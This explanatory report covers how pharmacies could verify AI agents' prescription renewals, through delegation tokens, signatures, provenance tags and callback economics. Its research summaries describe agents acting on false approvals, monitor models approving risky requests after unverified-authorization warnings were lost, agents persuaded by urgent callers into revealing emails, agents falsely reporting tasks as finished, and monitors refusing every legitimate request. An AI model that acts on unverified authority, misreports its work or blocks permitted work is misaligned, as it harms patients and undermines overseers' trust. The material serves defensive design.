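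Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested how an AI agent responds when it learns that a sender's identity is genuine. The agent received a message stating that an action, such as paying a $100 expense claim, had been approved, and had to decide whether to take that action. Every task came in two versions, one in which the approval was real and one in which it was false. The text was the same in both, so no agent could have told them apart. The experiment therefore measured how much the agent relied on the message.

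Claude acted on false approvals 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the message came from an authenticated sender with delegated authority. For Nemotron, an Nvidia model, the increase was 33 to 38 points. Both also acted on true approvals more often, by similar amounts, so authentication made the agents more willing to act but no better at telling true approvals from false ones.

Trusting an authenticated sender is often reasonable, since most tell the truth, but someone else may be using the sender's account. Discord, for example, confirmed that a police account was genuine but didn't find out who was using it.

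The effect also depends on the model and the setting. In a separate test, a label showing a verified identity made no difference to Claude, which never acted on the false approvals, or to Llama, which acted on 98% of them. The label cut Nemotron's rate from 50% to zero, but with it Nemotron also acted on far fewer true approvals. A pharmacy that put a "verified" badge on incoming messages could not assume that its AI agent would reject false approvals and still act on true ones.

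Zhu and colleagues then placed a fixed program between the agent and the action to check whether the proof of approval was valid, recent and meant for that action. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the action in 52% and 54% of trials, and the program blocked every request.

The program is designed to reject invalid proofs, so the zero is expected. That result will hold in practice only if every action has to pass through the program. An intruder who controls a legitimate signer could attach a valid proof to a false claim, and the program could accept it. If the program required two of three signers, the intruder would have to control two.

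A program can check flawlessly whether an action follows the rules without establishing whether the user wanted it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) draws this distinction and argues that the field uses the word "verified" for both. For example, a program can confirm that Jones's clinic allows its AI agent to renew blood-pressure drugs, but that permission doesn't show that Jones still wants Smith to take this one.

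### How "the patient says" becomes a fact

An honest AI agent can also give a request more authority than it deserves. Suppose Jones told Smith in March to stay on Calan SR, then took her off it in May because her pulse had become too slow. In June, while visiting her daughter, Smith asks a telehealth service for a renewal and mentions what Jones told her in March. The service uses one AI agent to interview patients, a second to summarize the interviews and a third to write to pharmacies.

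| Message | Text | What the next reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Interview note | "Patient says Dr. Jones told her to stay on Calan SR. Not confirmed with his clinic." | Whether Jones still holds this view |
| Summary | "Dr. Jones told patient to stay on Calan SR." | That the claim came from Smith and nobody checked it |
| Note to pharmacy | "Continuing Calan SR as directed by Dr. Jones." | That Jones had no part in this renewal |

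Each message plausibly shortens the one before it, and no agent had to invent anything. But the pharmacist now reads that Jones directed a treatment he had stopped. A pharmacist who knows and trusts Jones will probably find the note reassuring.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured this kind of loss. Eleven AI models acted as safety monitors and judged 40 requests that would be acceptable with proper authorization but risky without it, such as a $480 refund. Each request came with a note stating that the action was authorized. One version of the note attributed this claim to another AI agent and marked it as unverified. Another version stated the claim without the attribution or the warning.

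Removing the warning that the authorization was unverified raised one Llama model's approval rate from 5% to 60% and one Qwen model's from 9% to 98%. Without the warning, both models approved requests about as often as when the authorization was explicitly marked as verified, so they treated a missing warning much like a completed check. Some other models hardly responded to the warning, and a Mistral model approved every request even with it.

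Ordinary processing often removed the warning, even without an attacker. AI summarizers dropped it in 10% to 13% of the summaries Hu examined, or 17% counting summaries that only weakened it. Models that compressed notes for long-term storage lost it in 36% to 90% of cases.

The risk of losing or weakening a warning grows with the number of handovers. If each summary independently had a 17% chance of dropping or weakening the warning, its chance of surviving *n* summaries intact would be 0.83^*n*, or 57% after three and 39% after five. Real chains could be worse, because a weakened warning is presumably easier to drop later.

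Hu also tested a full chain with a summarizer, a storage step and a final monitor. The three monitors tested approved at most 5% of the risky requests when the warning was intact, but 57% to 81% when the requests reached them through the chain.

A better summarizer kept some wording about the missing verification 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries typically put the authorization first and the caveat at the end, where it was no longer clearly attached to the claim.

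Naming the source wasn't enough either. The Qwen model approved 87% of the risky requests when the label was "requester-reported" and 16% when it was "unverified". A doctor who reads "patient reports" understands that nobody has confirmed the statement, but an AI agent further down the chain may not interpret the phrase that way.

The warning also made monitors refuse legitimate requests. In the chain experiment, the same Qwen model refused every safe request while the warning was intact. Telling monitors to reject unverified authorization worked for two models, but it had the opposite effect on one and made another refuse many legitimate requests with verified authorization.

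Most of Hu's models were small and much less capable than the best systems of late 2026, which may write more faithful summaries. A stronger monitor still could not recover a warning that an earlier step had deleted. Hu recommends storing the verification status as separate data attached to the claim, so that no model has to rephrase it.

AI agents also write in other people's names. An agent drafting an insurance appeal for Jones to sign may write "I examined Mrs. Smith and found her blood pressure poorly controlled" based on a nurse's reading in the chart. The reading may be correct, but the insurer will believe that Jones took it himself.

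The Alberta College of Pharmacy's ban on chains of two intermediaries addresses this problem when the intermediaries are people. An AI agent that called a pharmacy would have no professional credential to give. It could answer a pharmacist's question about an unusual dose, but only from the same notes, and it might not know what an earlier summary had left out.

### Where software checks better than people

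Hofling's nurses were used to doctors who resented a refusal, and they had to keep working with those doctors afterwards. That pressure doesn't affect a program that enforces a rule against telephone orders.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test for AI voice agents, shows how software can enforce an identity check. An AI agent answers a utility's billing line and must ask for the account number, the full name and one further detail, such as a postal code. The software keeps the account locked until the details match, and blocks further attempts after three failures. Even if a caller convinced the agent, the account would stay locked. The agent could still make up a balance, because the lock only controls access to the real account.

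An earlier version, *VAmoS Bench* (2026), concerns a bank and depends more on the agent following its instructions. The agent may look up a customer's account to check the caller's answers, but it must not reveal anything until they match. Because the agent already has the information, a caller may be able to persuade it to reveal some before then.

A system resists urgency because its program is fixed, not because it is AI. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner after he told it that time was running out. A pharmacy that replaced its staff with an AI agent, but let the agent decide when to skip a callback, would still be vulnerable to impatient callers.

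Software can also check every credential, which no pharmacist has time to do. *MedArena* (2026), a website where clinicians compare AI models, can verify a US clinician's NPI automatically at sign-up. This check is quick, but an NPI alone proves little. A pharmacy's software could also query the state licensing board for every prescription, at any hour, and its checks would not become less thorough after repeated false alarms.

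An AI agent's mistakes would be more uniform than people's, though. Pharmacists differ in their judgment, so when an impostor deceives one, the next may still be suspicious. If a thousand pharmacies used the same AI agent, a story that worked at one would probably work at many others until somebody noticed and fixed the fault.

Software can keep a full record of each call, including what the caller claimed and which checks the agent made. The record should come from the systems that carry out the actions, because agents in Shapira and colleagues' study sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A pharmacy could also log its AI agent's requests that the checking program blocked, as Zhu and colleagues did. A sudden rise in blocked requests could reveal an impostor, or a faulty agent at a clinic, before any drug left the pharmacy.

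## What proof of origin and delegation can travel with a request?

The technology exists for a clinic to send a prescription renewal with a label for AI involvement, a digital signature, and a token that records what the doctor allowed an AI agent to do. But the US prescription format has no obvious field for AI origin, and developers have no production-ready standard for tracing permission through several AI agents back to a doctor. Even if both existed, a pharmacy could verify a renewal for a drug that the doctor stopped last month.

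### The people named in a prescription message

SCRIPT, the format for US electronic prescriptions, has fields for three people on the prescribing side: Prescriber, Supervisor and PrescriberAgent. In the older version 10.6, which NIST describes, every new prescription has exactly one Prescriber and at most one Supervisor.

The Supervisor field is for prescribers who work under a physician, as some nurse practitioners do, but it is weak evidence that the physician supervised anything. According to Canvas Medical's *Send Default Supervising Provider in New Prescription Messages*, the company's record system takes the name from the prescriber's staff profile. Office Practicum's system fills in whichever supervisor the prescriber chose last time, according to its *Proxy (Prescriber Agent)*. A pharmacist might therefore see Mark Jones's name because of how somebody set up the software, even if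 Jones knew nothing about the prescription.

PrescriberAgent is the closest thing to a field for an AI agent, since clinics should use it when the sender is not the prescriber. But Office Practicum defines a prescriber agent as "any individual who creates and transmits a prescription on behalf of a provider", which suggests a person. If a clinic typed "Renewal Assistant" into the name field, the pharmacist would have to guess whether that meant software or a staff member's job title.

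Surescripts warns that its sample messages are not all-inclusive, so the full standard may have a field that could show AI origin. If it doesn't, the free-text notes are the most likely place for a label like the one Doctronic promised Utah.

### The AI tag in health records

Clinics may soon have a better way to label AI's influence on their own records. HL7, a standards organization, maintains FHIR, a format that divides a health record into units called resources, such as a blood-pressure reading or a medication order. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide, requires software to tag every resource that AI has influenced with the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The tag goes in a security field at the top of the resource. HL7 explains that every type of resource has this field, so a program can always look for the tag in the same place.

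Software can also tag part of a resource. If Jones chose the quantity for Mary Smith's renewal and his clinic's AI agent wrote the directions, the HL7 guide allows the software to put the AIAST code on the directions alone.

The tag shows that AI was involved but not how. Jones's agent might have summarized the chart, drafted the order or decided on the renewal by itself. Any of these could produce the same tag, because the guide's threshold is "influenced". If clinics read that word broadly, most orders will soon have the tag and few people will have a reason to look at it.

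A separate resource called Provenance can supply the details. According to HL7, an AI Provenance record covers the model, the input and the output, and can include any human review. For Smith's renewal, it might show that the agent read the chart at 10:40 and that Jones approved the draft at 10:42. A doctor at another clinic could then tell this renewal from one that no physician had opened, although the record would show only that Jones clicked a button.

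The guide does not require a Provenance record for every tagged resource, and a recipient who gets only the order won't get the record with it. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a blog post about the guide, describes three remedies:

- The receiver's software can treat the tag as a prompt to search for a Provenance record.
- The sender can put the Provenance record inside the order.
- The receiver can request the order and its Provenance record in a single query.

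Two of these require searching the clinic's database, which a pharmacy usually can't do. Putting the record inside the order would work better for a pharmacy, if the prescription format could carry it.

HL7 put a version of the guide to a ballot in January 2026. The current build is still a ballot version for trial use, and HL7 states that it is not an authorized publication.

### How a label gets lost

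Suppose Jones's clinic adds the AIAST tag to Smith's renewal. To reach the pharmacy, the renewal has to become a SCRIPT message, and SCRIPT belongs to a different standards body. The clinic's software may drop the tag at this point or turn it into a sentence in the notes. Even a sentence in the notes can disappear later:

- **Translation.** Surescripts requires some address details because messages may need translation between versions of SCRIPT. If a newer version gained a field for AI origin, its contents would have nowhere to go in an older one.
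- **Fax.** The pharmacy receives a picture of a page. A tag stored in the clinic's data appears on it only if the clinic's template prints the tag.
- **Telephone.** A nurse reads out the drug, the dose and the directions, and probably skips a note about software.
- **Retyping.** A pharmacy technician copies a faxed order into a program that may have no place for the label.
- **Display.** The label arrives intact, but the pharmacist's screen hides it behind a menu.

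Everyone involved may be doing their job properly. But once the label is gone, Smith's renewal looks the same as one that never had a label, so a pharmacist can't treat a missing label as evidence that a person made the decision. A required field with the options "AI involved", "no AI involved" and "unknown" would at least make the missing information visible.

Labels also depend on the honesty of the sender and of anyone who handles the message on the way. A company could leave the label off to avoid extra scrutiny, and an intermediary could remove it. A digital signature would expose the removal but not the sender's omission.

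### Signing a renewal, step by step

To sign Smith's renewal, Jones's clinic first needs a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software then does the following:

1. It puts the renewal into a fixed form, with the fields in a set order and no stray spaces. Otherwise two programs could store the same content as different bytes.
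2. It runs those bytes through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a message of any length into a 256-bit number called a digest. Changing a single character gives a completely different digest.
3. It combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature.
4. It sends the renewal, the signature and an identifier for the key.

The pharmacy's software looks up the clinic's public key, calculates the digest of the renewal it received, and uses the key to check the signature against that digest. The Agentic AI Foundation describes essentially the same procedure for checking the descriptions that some AI agents publish about themselves.

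A small example with RSA, an older signature method, shows why the pharmacy can check a signature without being able to make one. Suppose the clinic's public key is the pair of numbers 55 and 3, its private key is 27, and the renewal's digest is 8. To sign the renewal, the clinic raises 8 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature. The pharmacy raises 2 to the power of 3 and gets 8, which matches the digest. If someone had altered the renewal so that its digest was 9, the check would fail.

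In general, with digest *h*, public key (*n*, *e*) and private key *d*, the signature is *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, and the pharmacy checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* = *h*. An attacker who factors 55 into 5 × 11 could work out the private key. Real RSA keys typically use an *n* of more than 600 digits to make factoring impractical, and real systems pad the digest before signing it.

### What a valid signature proves

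A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the key's owner read them. If the agent misread the refills field and Jones signed without looking, the signature would protect the error from alteration on its way to the pharmacy.

The evidence also depends on where the clinic keeps the key. Many systems could hold one key for the whole clinic and sign every outgoing message automatically. The pharmacy would then learn only that the clinic's system had sent the renewal. A signature from a key on a device that Jones unlocks with his fingerprint is better evidence that Jones was there. The signing rule for controlled substances tries to do something similar with two-factor authentication.

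Somebody could also resend Smith's March renewal in June, and its signature would still be valid. The sample SCRIPT message contains an ID and the time of sending. If the signature covered both, a pharmacy could use them to reject duplicates and old messages.

A clinic's signature on a prescription would no longer verify if an e-prescribing network changed the message, whether by restructuring the directions with Surescripts' Sig IQ tool or by translating between versions of SCRIPT. The network could check the clinic's signature, change the message and add its own signature, but the pharmacy would then be relying on the network again. Or the network could forward the signed original with the changed version, so the pharmacist could see which words came from the clinic. This would be useful even without any AI.

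Faxing the renewal defeats the signature altogether, since the pharmacy receives an image and can't recover the original bytes from it.

### A token for one pharmacy and one day

A delegation token is a short signed file that Jones's agent sends with each request. It can show what Jones allowed the agent to do, which a signature from the clinic doesn't. The DEA's sample agreement does much the same for a human authorized agent.

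Such tokens are usually based on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that one program contacts one service. Developers who use OAuth unchanged for AI agents tend to either let the agent impersonate the person by reusing the person's token or give the agent a broad, permanent key.

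An extension called token exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, avoids this. A program trades the user's token for a new one that identifies both the user and the program. Suppose Jones wants his agent to renew any of 12 blood-pressure drugs at Main Street Pharmacy, for today only:

1. Jones logs in, and the clinic's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, gives him a token.
2. The agent obtains a token of its own by proving its identity with its own key.
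3. The agent sends both tokens to the server and asks for one to use at Main Street Pharmacy.
4. The server checks that Jones has allowed this, then signs and issues the new token.

| Part of the token | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Jones's clinic |
| Subject, the person on whose behalf the agent acts | Mark Jones |
| Actor, the party making the request | The clinic's renewal agent |
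| Audience, the only receiver that should accept it | Main Street Pharmacy |
| Permission | Renew any of 12 listed drugs |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today |
| Key confirmation | A fingerprint of the agent's public key |

OAuth permissions are usually short labels such as "renew", which are too crude to specify a list of drugs. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, notes that a further extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detailed permissions. Clinics and pharmacies would still have to agree on a format for writing "these 12 drugs", and no US pharmacy network appears to have published one.

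When the renewal arrives, the pharmacy's software checks the clinic's signature on the token, then compares the request with each part of the token. The key confirmation matters because anyone who has a copy of a plain token can use it. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent also signs a fresh message with its private key, which a thief who had copied only the token couldn't do. A DPoP proof covers the web address and time of the request but not the prescription, so the agent should sign the renewal as well.

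| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's Calan SR at 2 p.m. today | Accepted | Everything matches |
| The same renewal tomorrow morning | Rejected | The token has expired |
| Oxycodone | Rejected | The drug is not on the list |
| Calan SR at another pharmacy | Rejected | The token has a different audience |
| Calan SR, sent by a thief with a copied token | Rejected | The thief lacks the agent's key |
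| Calan SR, which Jones stopped last month | Accepted | The token contains nothing about Smith's treatment |

The last request is the kind of mistake that matters most to Smith, and it passes because Jones gave the agent permission for a list of drugs rather than for her prescription. The clinic could instead issue a separate token for each renewal, after its server confirms that the drug is still on the patient's medication list. Jones wouldn't have to do anything extra, and the pharmacy would know that the clinic had checked its own list that day. The check would still miss a drug that another doctor had stopped.

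### Handing the permission on

The clinic's agent might pass Smith's renewal to an outside company's messaging agent instead of contacting the pharmacy itself. The first agent's token covers 12 drugs until 6 p.m., but the messaging agent needs authority for only one drug for one patient, so the clinic's server can issue it a token that covers only Smith's Calan SR and expires at 3 p.m. The new token still lists Jones as the subject, but the messaging agent is now the actor and the renewal agent is listed as an earlier actor.

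The second token should permit only requests that the first also permits. A cautious receiver can enforce this by accepting only requests that both tokens permit. If the messaging agent's token mistakenly allowed 20 drugs until midnight, a pharmacy that checked both tokens would still refuse requests for drugs outside the original 12 or requests made after 6 p.m.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, would require this narrowing. Receivers would have to validate the whole chain of delegations, and each person or agent that delegates would have to do so explicitly. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets receivers cap the length of a chain, as Alberta's pharmacy guidance does for human intermediaries.

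A pharmacy that sees only the last token has to trust that the issuer narrowed the permission correctly. That may be reasonable while one clinic's server issues every token. That trust is harder to justify if the outside company runs its own server, because the pharmacy needs evidence from both servers. The list of earlier actors doesn't provide that evidence, since under RFC 8693 the list is only informational and receivers should not base access decisions on it.

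*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation's 2025 paper, found no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions through repeated delegation. Six months later, *AI Identity* still found no production-ready standard that let every receiver trace permission through several AI agents to the person who first gave it. NIST mentions one attempt, a specification called Transaction Tokens, which would pass the details of a permission along a chain of programs.

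### Taking the permission back

Suppose Jones discovers at noon that his agent is approving renewals that it should send to him. He would presumably rather tell the clinic's server to revoke the token than wait for it to expire at 6 p.m.

Revocation works only if the pharmacy finds out that the token has been revoked. Its software can check the token with the clinic's server before each prescription renewal, but then the pharmacy can't safely accept anything while that server is down. If it checks every 15 minutes instead, the agent can keep using a revoked token for up to 15 minutes. The clinic can also issue tokens that expire after five minutes and stop replacing them when it withdraws permission, so the pharmacy needs no separate check. The messaging agent's narrower token also has to stop working, and the clinic's server can ensure this only if it tracks which token each one came from.

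None of this recalls the renewals that the agent sent before noon. For those the clinic would have to send CancelRx messages.

### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes three linked tokens: one that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that the user signs. The receiver checks that the delegation token refers to valid versions of the other two. In the token-exchange example, the clinic's server signs instead, so the pharmacy has to trust the clinic's account of what Jones allowed. If Jones signed the delegation himself, the pharmacy would have more direct evidence, but every doctor would then need to protect a signing key. No pharmacy standard appears to have adopted this research proposal.

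The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard that the paper builds on, has published its own white paper. It sets out which existing tools developers can use now and which problems remain unsolved, but it is not a specification that a vendor could build to.

NIST's work is less complete than its output might suggest. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for AI agents. Its questions included how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its actions to a human's authorization so that nobody could later deny them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Two blog posts followed, one in August and *Design Tenets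 for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

The project itself is still at the planning stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST center responsible, lists a summary of the comments but still treats the project description as future work. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

The project's scope is a bigger problem for pharmacies than its pace. Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside an organization, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later phases. An unfamiliar clinic's agent that sends a pharmacy a renewal request is one of these external agents.

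The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets AI agents from different companies work together, is more mature. It reached version 1.0 in 2026 under the Linux Foundation, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*, and its supporters include Google and Microsoft. An agent that uses it publishes an "agent card" at a fixed web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, version and skills, but a signature is optional.

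A signed card works like a business card that nobody can alter. A pharmacy could use it to verify that a certain company published the card and that the card lists prescription renewal as a skill, but not whether Jones had allowed the agent to renew anything for Smith. The agent would still need a delegation token to prove that.

Work on other internet standards is at an earlier stage. Flanagan (2026) reported in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that several groups discussed identifying AI agents at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which developed OAuth. One session, on tracing delegation, was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to decide whether a topic deserves a working group.

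| Work | What a pharmacy could use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* | A delegation that the doctor signs | Research proposal |
| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | Advice on existing tools | White paper |
| *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | Rules for checking a whole chain | Proposal |
| NIST project (NCCoE) | Nothing yet for agents from outside | Planning |
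| A2A 1.0 (Tyk) | A description of the agent, possibly signed | Released |
| AI tag and Provenance (HL7) | A label, if it survives conversion to SCRIPT | Ballot draft |

### Cost and approval fatigue

Signatures require negligible computing power. Surescripts handles an average of about 84 prescriptions a second, and one ordinary server can check thousands of signatures a second. The expensive part would be changing the software at clinics, networks and nearly every US pharmacy, then issuing keys and replacing lost ones. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what this would cost for prescriptions. US health care has already introduced digital signatures for controlled substances, but under a federal rule.

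Doctors' attention is also limited. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" automatically. If Jones had to authorize every token himself, he might approve them as carelessly as a busy doctor approves renewals. A single authorization each morning would be easier to take seriously, but it would cover patients whose charts he hadn't looked at.

Giving the agent Jones's password is easier for a clinic than using delegation tokens. NIST reports that people commonly share their credentials with agents, and argues that this will continue unless the secure method is also the easy one. If a pharmacy accepted tokens but also accepted messages from Jones's ordinary account, clinics would have little reason to switch to tokens.

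### Privacy

Flanagan objects that identifying an agent can reveal a lot about its user. An agent that books a flight might disclose a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveler's employer doesn't know about. If every service sees the same permanent identifier, the services can also combine their information about the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests including a summary of the agent's goal in the token so that the service can guide the agent, but that summary could easily contain the sort of information that worries Flanagan.

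The objection is weaker for Smith's renewal, because the pharmacy needs her name and Jones's anyway. It matters more when a patient's own agent asks ten pharmacies the price of an HIV drug, since they don't need the patient's name to quote a price. Flanagan points out that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

With selective disclosure, the issuer signs a scrambled version of each item in a token, and the holder reveals only the items a particular receiver needs. Jones's agent could prove that it may renew Calan SR without showing the other 11 drugs on the list. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual's IETF draft with no official standing, proposed this for agent cards because they expose all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looks. The draft was due to expire in September 2026.

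### Stolen keys

Tokens and keys are also attractive to thieves, and NIST notes that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September 2026, NIST published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines cover how organizations issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

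A thief who stole the token from the example, along with the agent's key, could renew 12 blood-pressure drugs at one pharmacy until 6 p.m., which is far less than Jones's password would allow. Theft of the clinic's signing key would be much more serious, because the thief could issue tokens in the name of every doctor there. The clinic would then have to revoke the key, which would also invalidate every genuine token signed with it.

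Some systems keep credentials in a vault and give the agent only a reference to them, so a thief can't copy them from the agent. But an attacker who can persuade the agent to send a false renewal doesn't need to copy them, because the agent would use its own key and the pharmacy would see a valid token and signature.

### Whose keys should a pharmacy trust?

Anyone can create a pair of keys and call it "Jonesville Family Clinic". An A2A signature can include the web address where the receiver should fetch the public key, so an impostor could sign with his own key, give his own address and pass the signature check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends that receivers decide in advance which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys, and what to do when an issuer revokes one.

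If each pharmacy kept its own list of clinics, a thousand pharmacies and a thousand clinics would need up to a million separate arrangements. A shared registry would need only 2,000 enrollments. In a filing to NIST, GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, proposed a naming service that ties each agent to a web address, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). That would show who controls the address, but not whether the clinic employs a licensed doctor.

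Surescripts might be a more natural choice for prescriptions, since it already keeps a directory of prescribers and connects to nearly all US pharmacies. State licensing boards know who may prescribe, but a pharmacy would have to deal with dozens of them. The federal government has no ready model either. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents.

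The registry's operator would have to check each applicant's identity, the step at which controls failed to stop Benjamin Washington. If an impostor like him registered under Jones's name, he could issue valid tokens to his own AI agents, and every pharmacy that relied on the shared registry would accept them.

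## Which requests need an independent check, and who is liable without one?

A pharmacy that could verify every signature and token would still have to decide which renewals to check by telephone. Calling about all of them would probably cost more than it saved, but a call about an unusually risky one can be worth several times its cost. If nobody calls and the renewal harms the patient, US law doesn't clearly establish how the AI company, the named prescriber, the e-prescribing network and the pharmacy share liability.

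### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a request is false or wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the problem, and *H* the harm that finding it avoids. A check is worth making when its average benefit, *p* · *d* · *H*, exceeds its burden, *C*, which includes staff time and the harm that delay does to patients whose requests were genuine.

Suppose a callback catches 80% of bad requests, and catching one prevents $50,000 of harm, roughly the cost of a serious hospital stay. If one request in 10,000 is bad, each callback is worth 0.0001 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $4. If one in 500 is bad, each is worth $80.

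Suppose the callback costs $15 in staff time at the pharmacy and the clinic. If one delayed patient in 5,000 misses enough doses to suffer $50,000 of harm, delay adds an average of $10 per call. At a total of $25, the callback is worth making for the riskier request but not for the safer one, and it breaks even when one request in 1,600 is bad. These figures are illustrative because nobody has published *p* for ordinary renewals.

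The relevant *p* is the chance that this particular request is bad, given what the pharmacist already knows. Even if the average is one in 10,000, a small group of requests can be much riskier, and cheap automatic checks can help find them. A license lookup that costs five cents and finds only a tenth of bad requests is still worth 50 cents at that average, so a pharmacy should run it every time. The pharmacy can then reserve callbacks for requests that fail the lookup, although most of those will still be genuine.

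The value of *d* depends on the type of error and whom the pharmacist calls. Suppose one renewal in 200 is for a drug that a doctor has stopped, and that these renewals cause an average of $1,000 in harm, since many do none. The AI company that issued the renewal may have only the patient's answers and her dispensing history. If a call to the company finds 10% of these errors, it is worth 50 cents. A call to the clinic that stopped the drug might find 90% and be worth $4.50. Neither call is worth $25, but an automatic query of the clinic's current medication list might well be worth its cost.

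Data from Utah give a rough idea of *p* for AI renewals. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September 2026, and its AI system completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which cites the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the system over safety. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, at least one completed renewal in 46 had such a problem. A $25 check that found 80% of these problems would pay for itself if they caused more than about $1,440 of harm each, on average.

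The harm may be lower than that. Doctronic says there were no adverse events, and a reviewer's safety concern doesn't mean the patient would have been harmed. But physicians may have stopped some of these renewals before they reached a pharmacy, so the absence of adverse events is weak evidence of what would happen without the reviewers.

### Where the formula fails

The formula treats each request separately, but software can repeat one fault thousands of times. Suppose an update makes an AI system overlook a drug interaction in 1,000 renewals. If the first pharmacist to notice calls the company and gets it to stop the other 999, a check that the formula values at $4 is worth about $4,000. Further calls about the same fault would add almost nothing.

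The pharmacy still has to spend staff time on the call, while most of the benefit goes to other pharmacies' patients, so a pharmacy that considered only its own customers would reasonably skip it. The AI company and the network handle far more of the renewals, so they have a better reason to pay for such checks. Checking a random sample may be enough to find a common fault.

Attackers also adapt to the checks. If pharmacies call about oxycodone prescriptions for 90 tablets, forgers will ask for 60, and the old estimate of *p* for smaller orders will be too low. A successful callback policy also lowers *p* by deterring forgers. A pharmacy that followed the formula might then conclude that callbacks were a waste of money, drop them and attract the forgers again. Calling about a few low-risk requests at random would help with both problems, even though each call looks too expensive.

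Also, the person who pays for a check is rarely the person it protects. The pharmacy pays for a call that keeps the patient out of the hospital. Liability can correct this by making the pharmacy, or somebody else who could have checked, pay for the patient's harm. US negligence law has long had a similar formula. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, partly because they seldom have the numbers.

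### What each check can find

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Callback to the named prescriber | The prescriber never sent the request | A poor decision that the prescriber confirms without looking again |
| Independent records | A false address, a lapsed license, a different dose, an interacting drug | Anything the records don't contain |
| Limits on drugs and volume | A request outside the limits | A harmful request within them |
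| Holding unusual requests | A pattern that appears over the next few hours | A faulty renewal that looks routine |
| Logged human decision | Who approved the request, when, and which records they opened | Whether they thought about it |

A callback is most useful against an impostor. It is much less useful for catching a faulty AI renewal, because the company can truthfully confirm that it sent the prescription. To catch the error, the pharmacist would have to ask someone whose information differs from the AI system's.

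Independent records vary widely in what they contain. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 2026 memorandum, a full health record may show a slow pulse, worsening kidney tests, a recent pregnancy, or an allergic reaction after a single dose, which a dispensing history would not. A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, for example, matters for a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant, but she may not mention it. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

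Limits reduce *H* even when nobody detects a fault. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed an initial 30-day supply, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician review twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months. If Doctronic wrongly renewed one of these drugs, the error could last only until the next visit.

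Limits can also conflict with the law if a pharmacy uses them to refuse prescriptions. A 2024 Minnesota law bars pharmacists from refusing an opioid prescription solely because its dose exceeds a preset threshold. A pharmacy there could call the doctor when a dose exceeds the threshold, but it would need another reason to refuse the prescription.

How much harm a hold does depends on how many tablets the patient has left, which the pharmacy can estimate from the last supply. If Mary Smith has enough for a week, waiting until tomorrow does her almost no harm. If she has run out, an emergency refill may cover the wait. This makes checking safer for most patients, but it doesn't help if her doctor stopped the drug.

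A logged human decision does little to help the pharmacist at the counter, who usually can't see the log. It is mainly useful later, when a patient or a court wants to know who approved the renewal and on what information. Reviewers might also take more care if they know somebody may read the log, though nobody seems to have measured this for renewals.

### The case against checking more

Not taking prescribed medicine also harms patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy quotes estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. If extra checks left many patients without medicine, the checks could easily do more harm than the faulty renewals they stopped.

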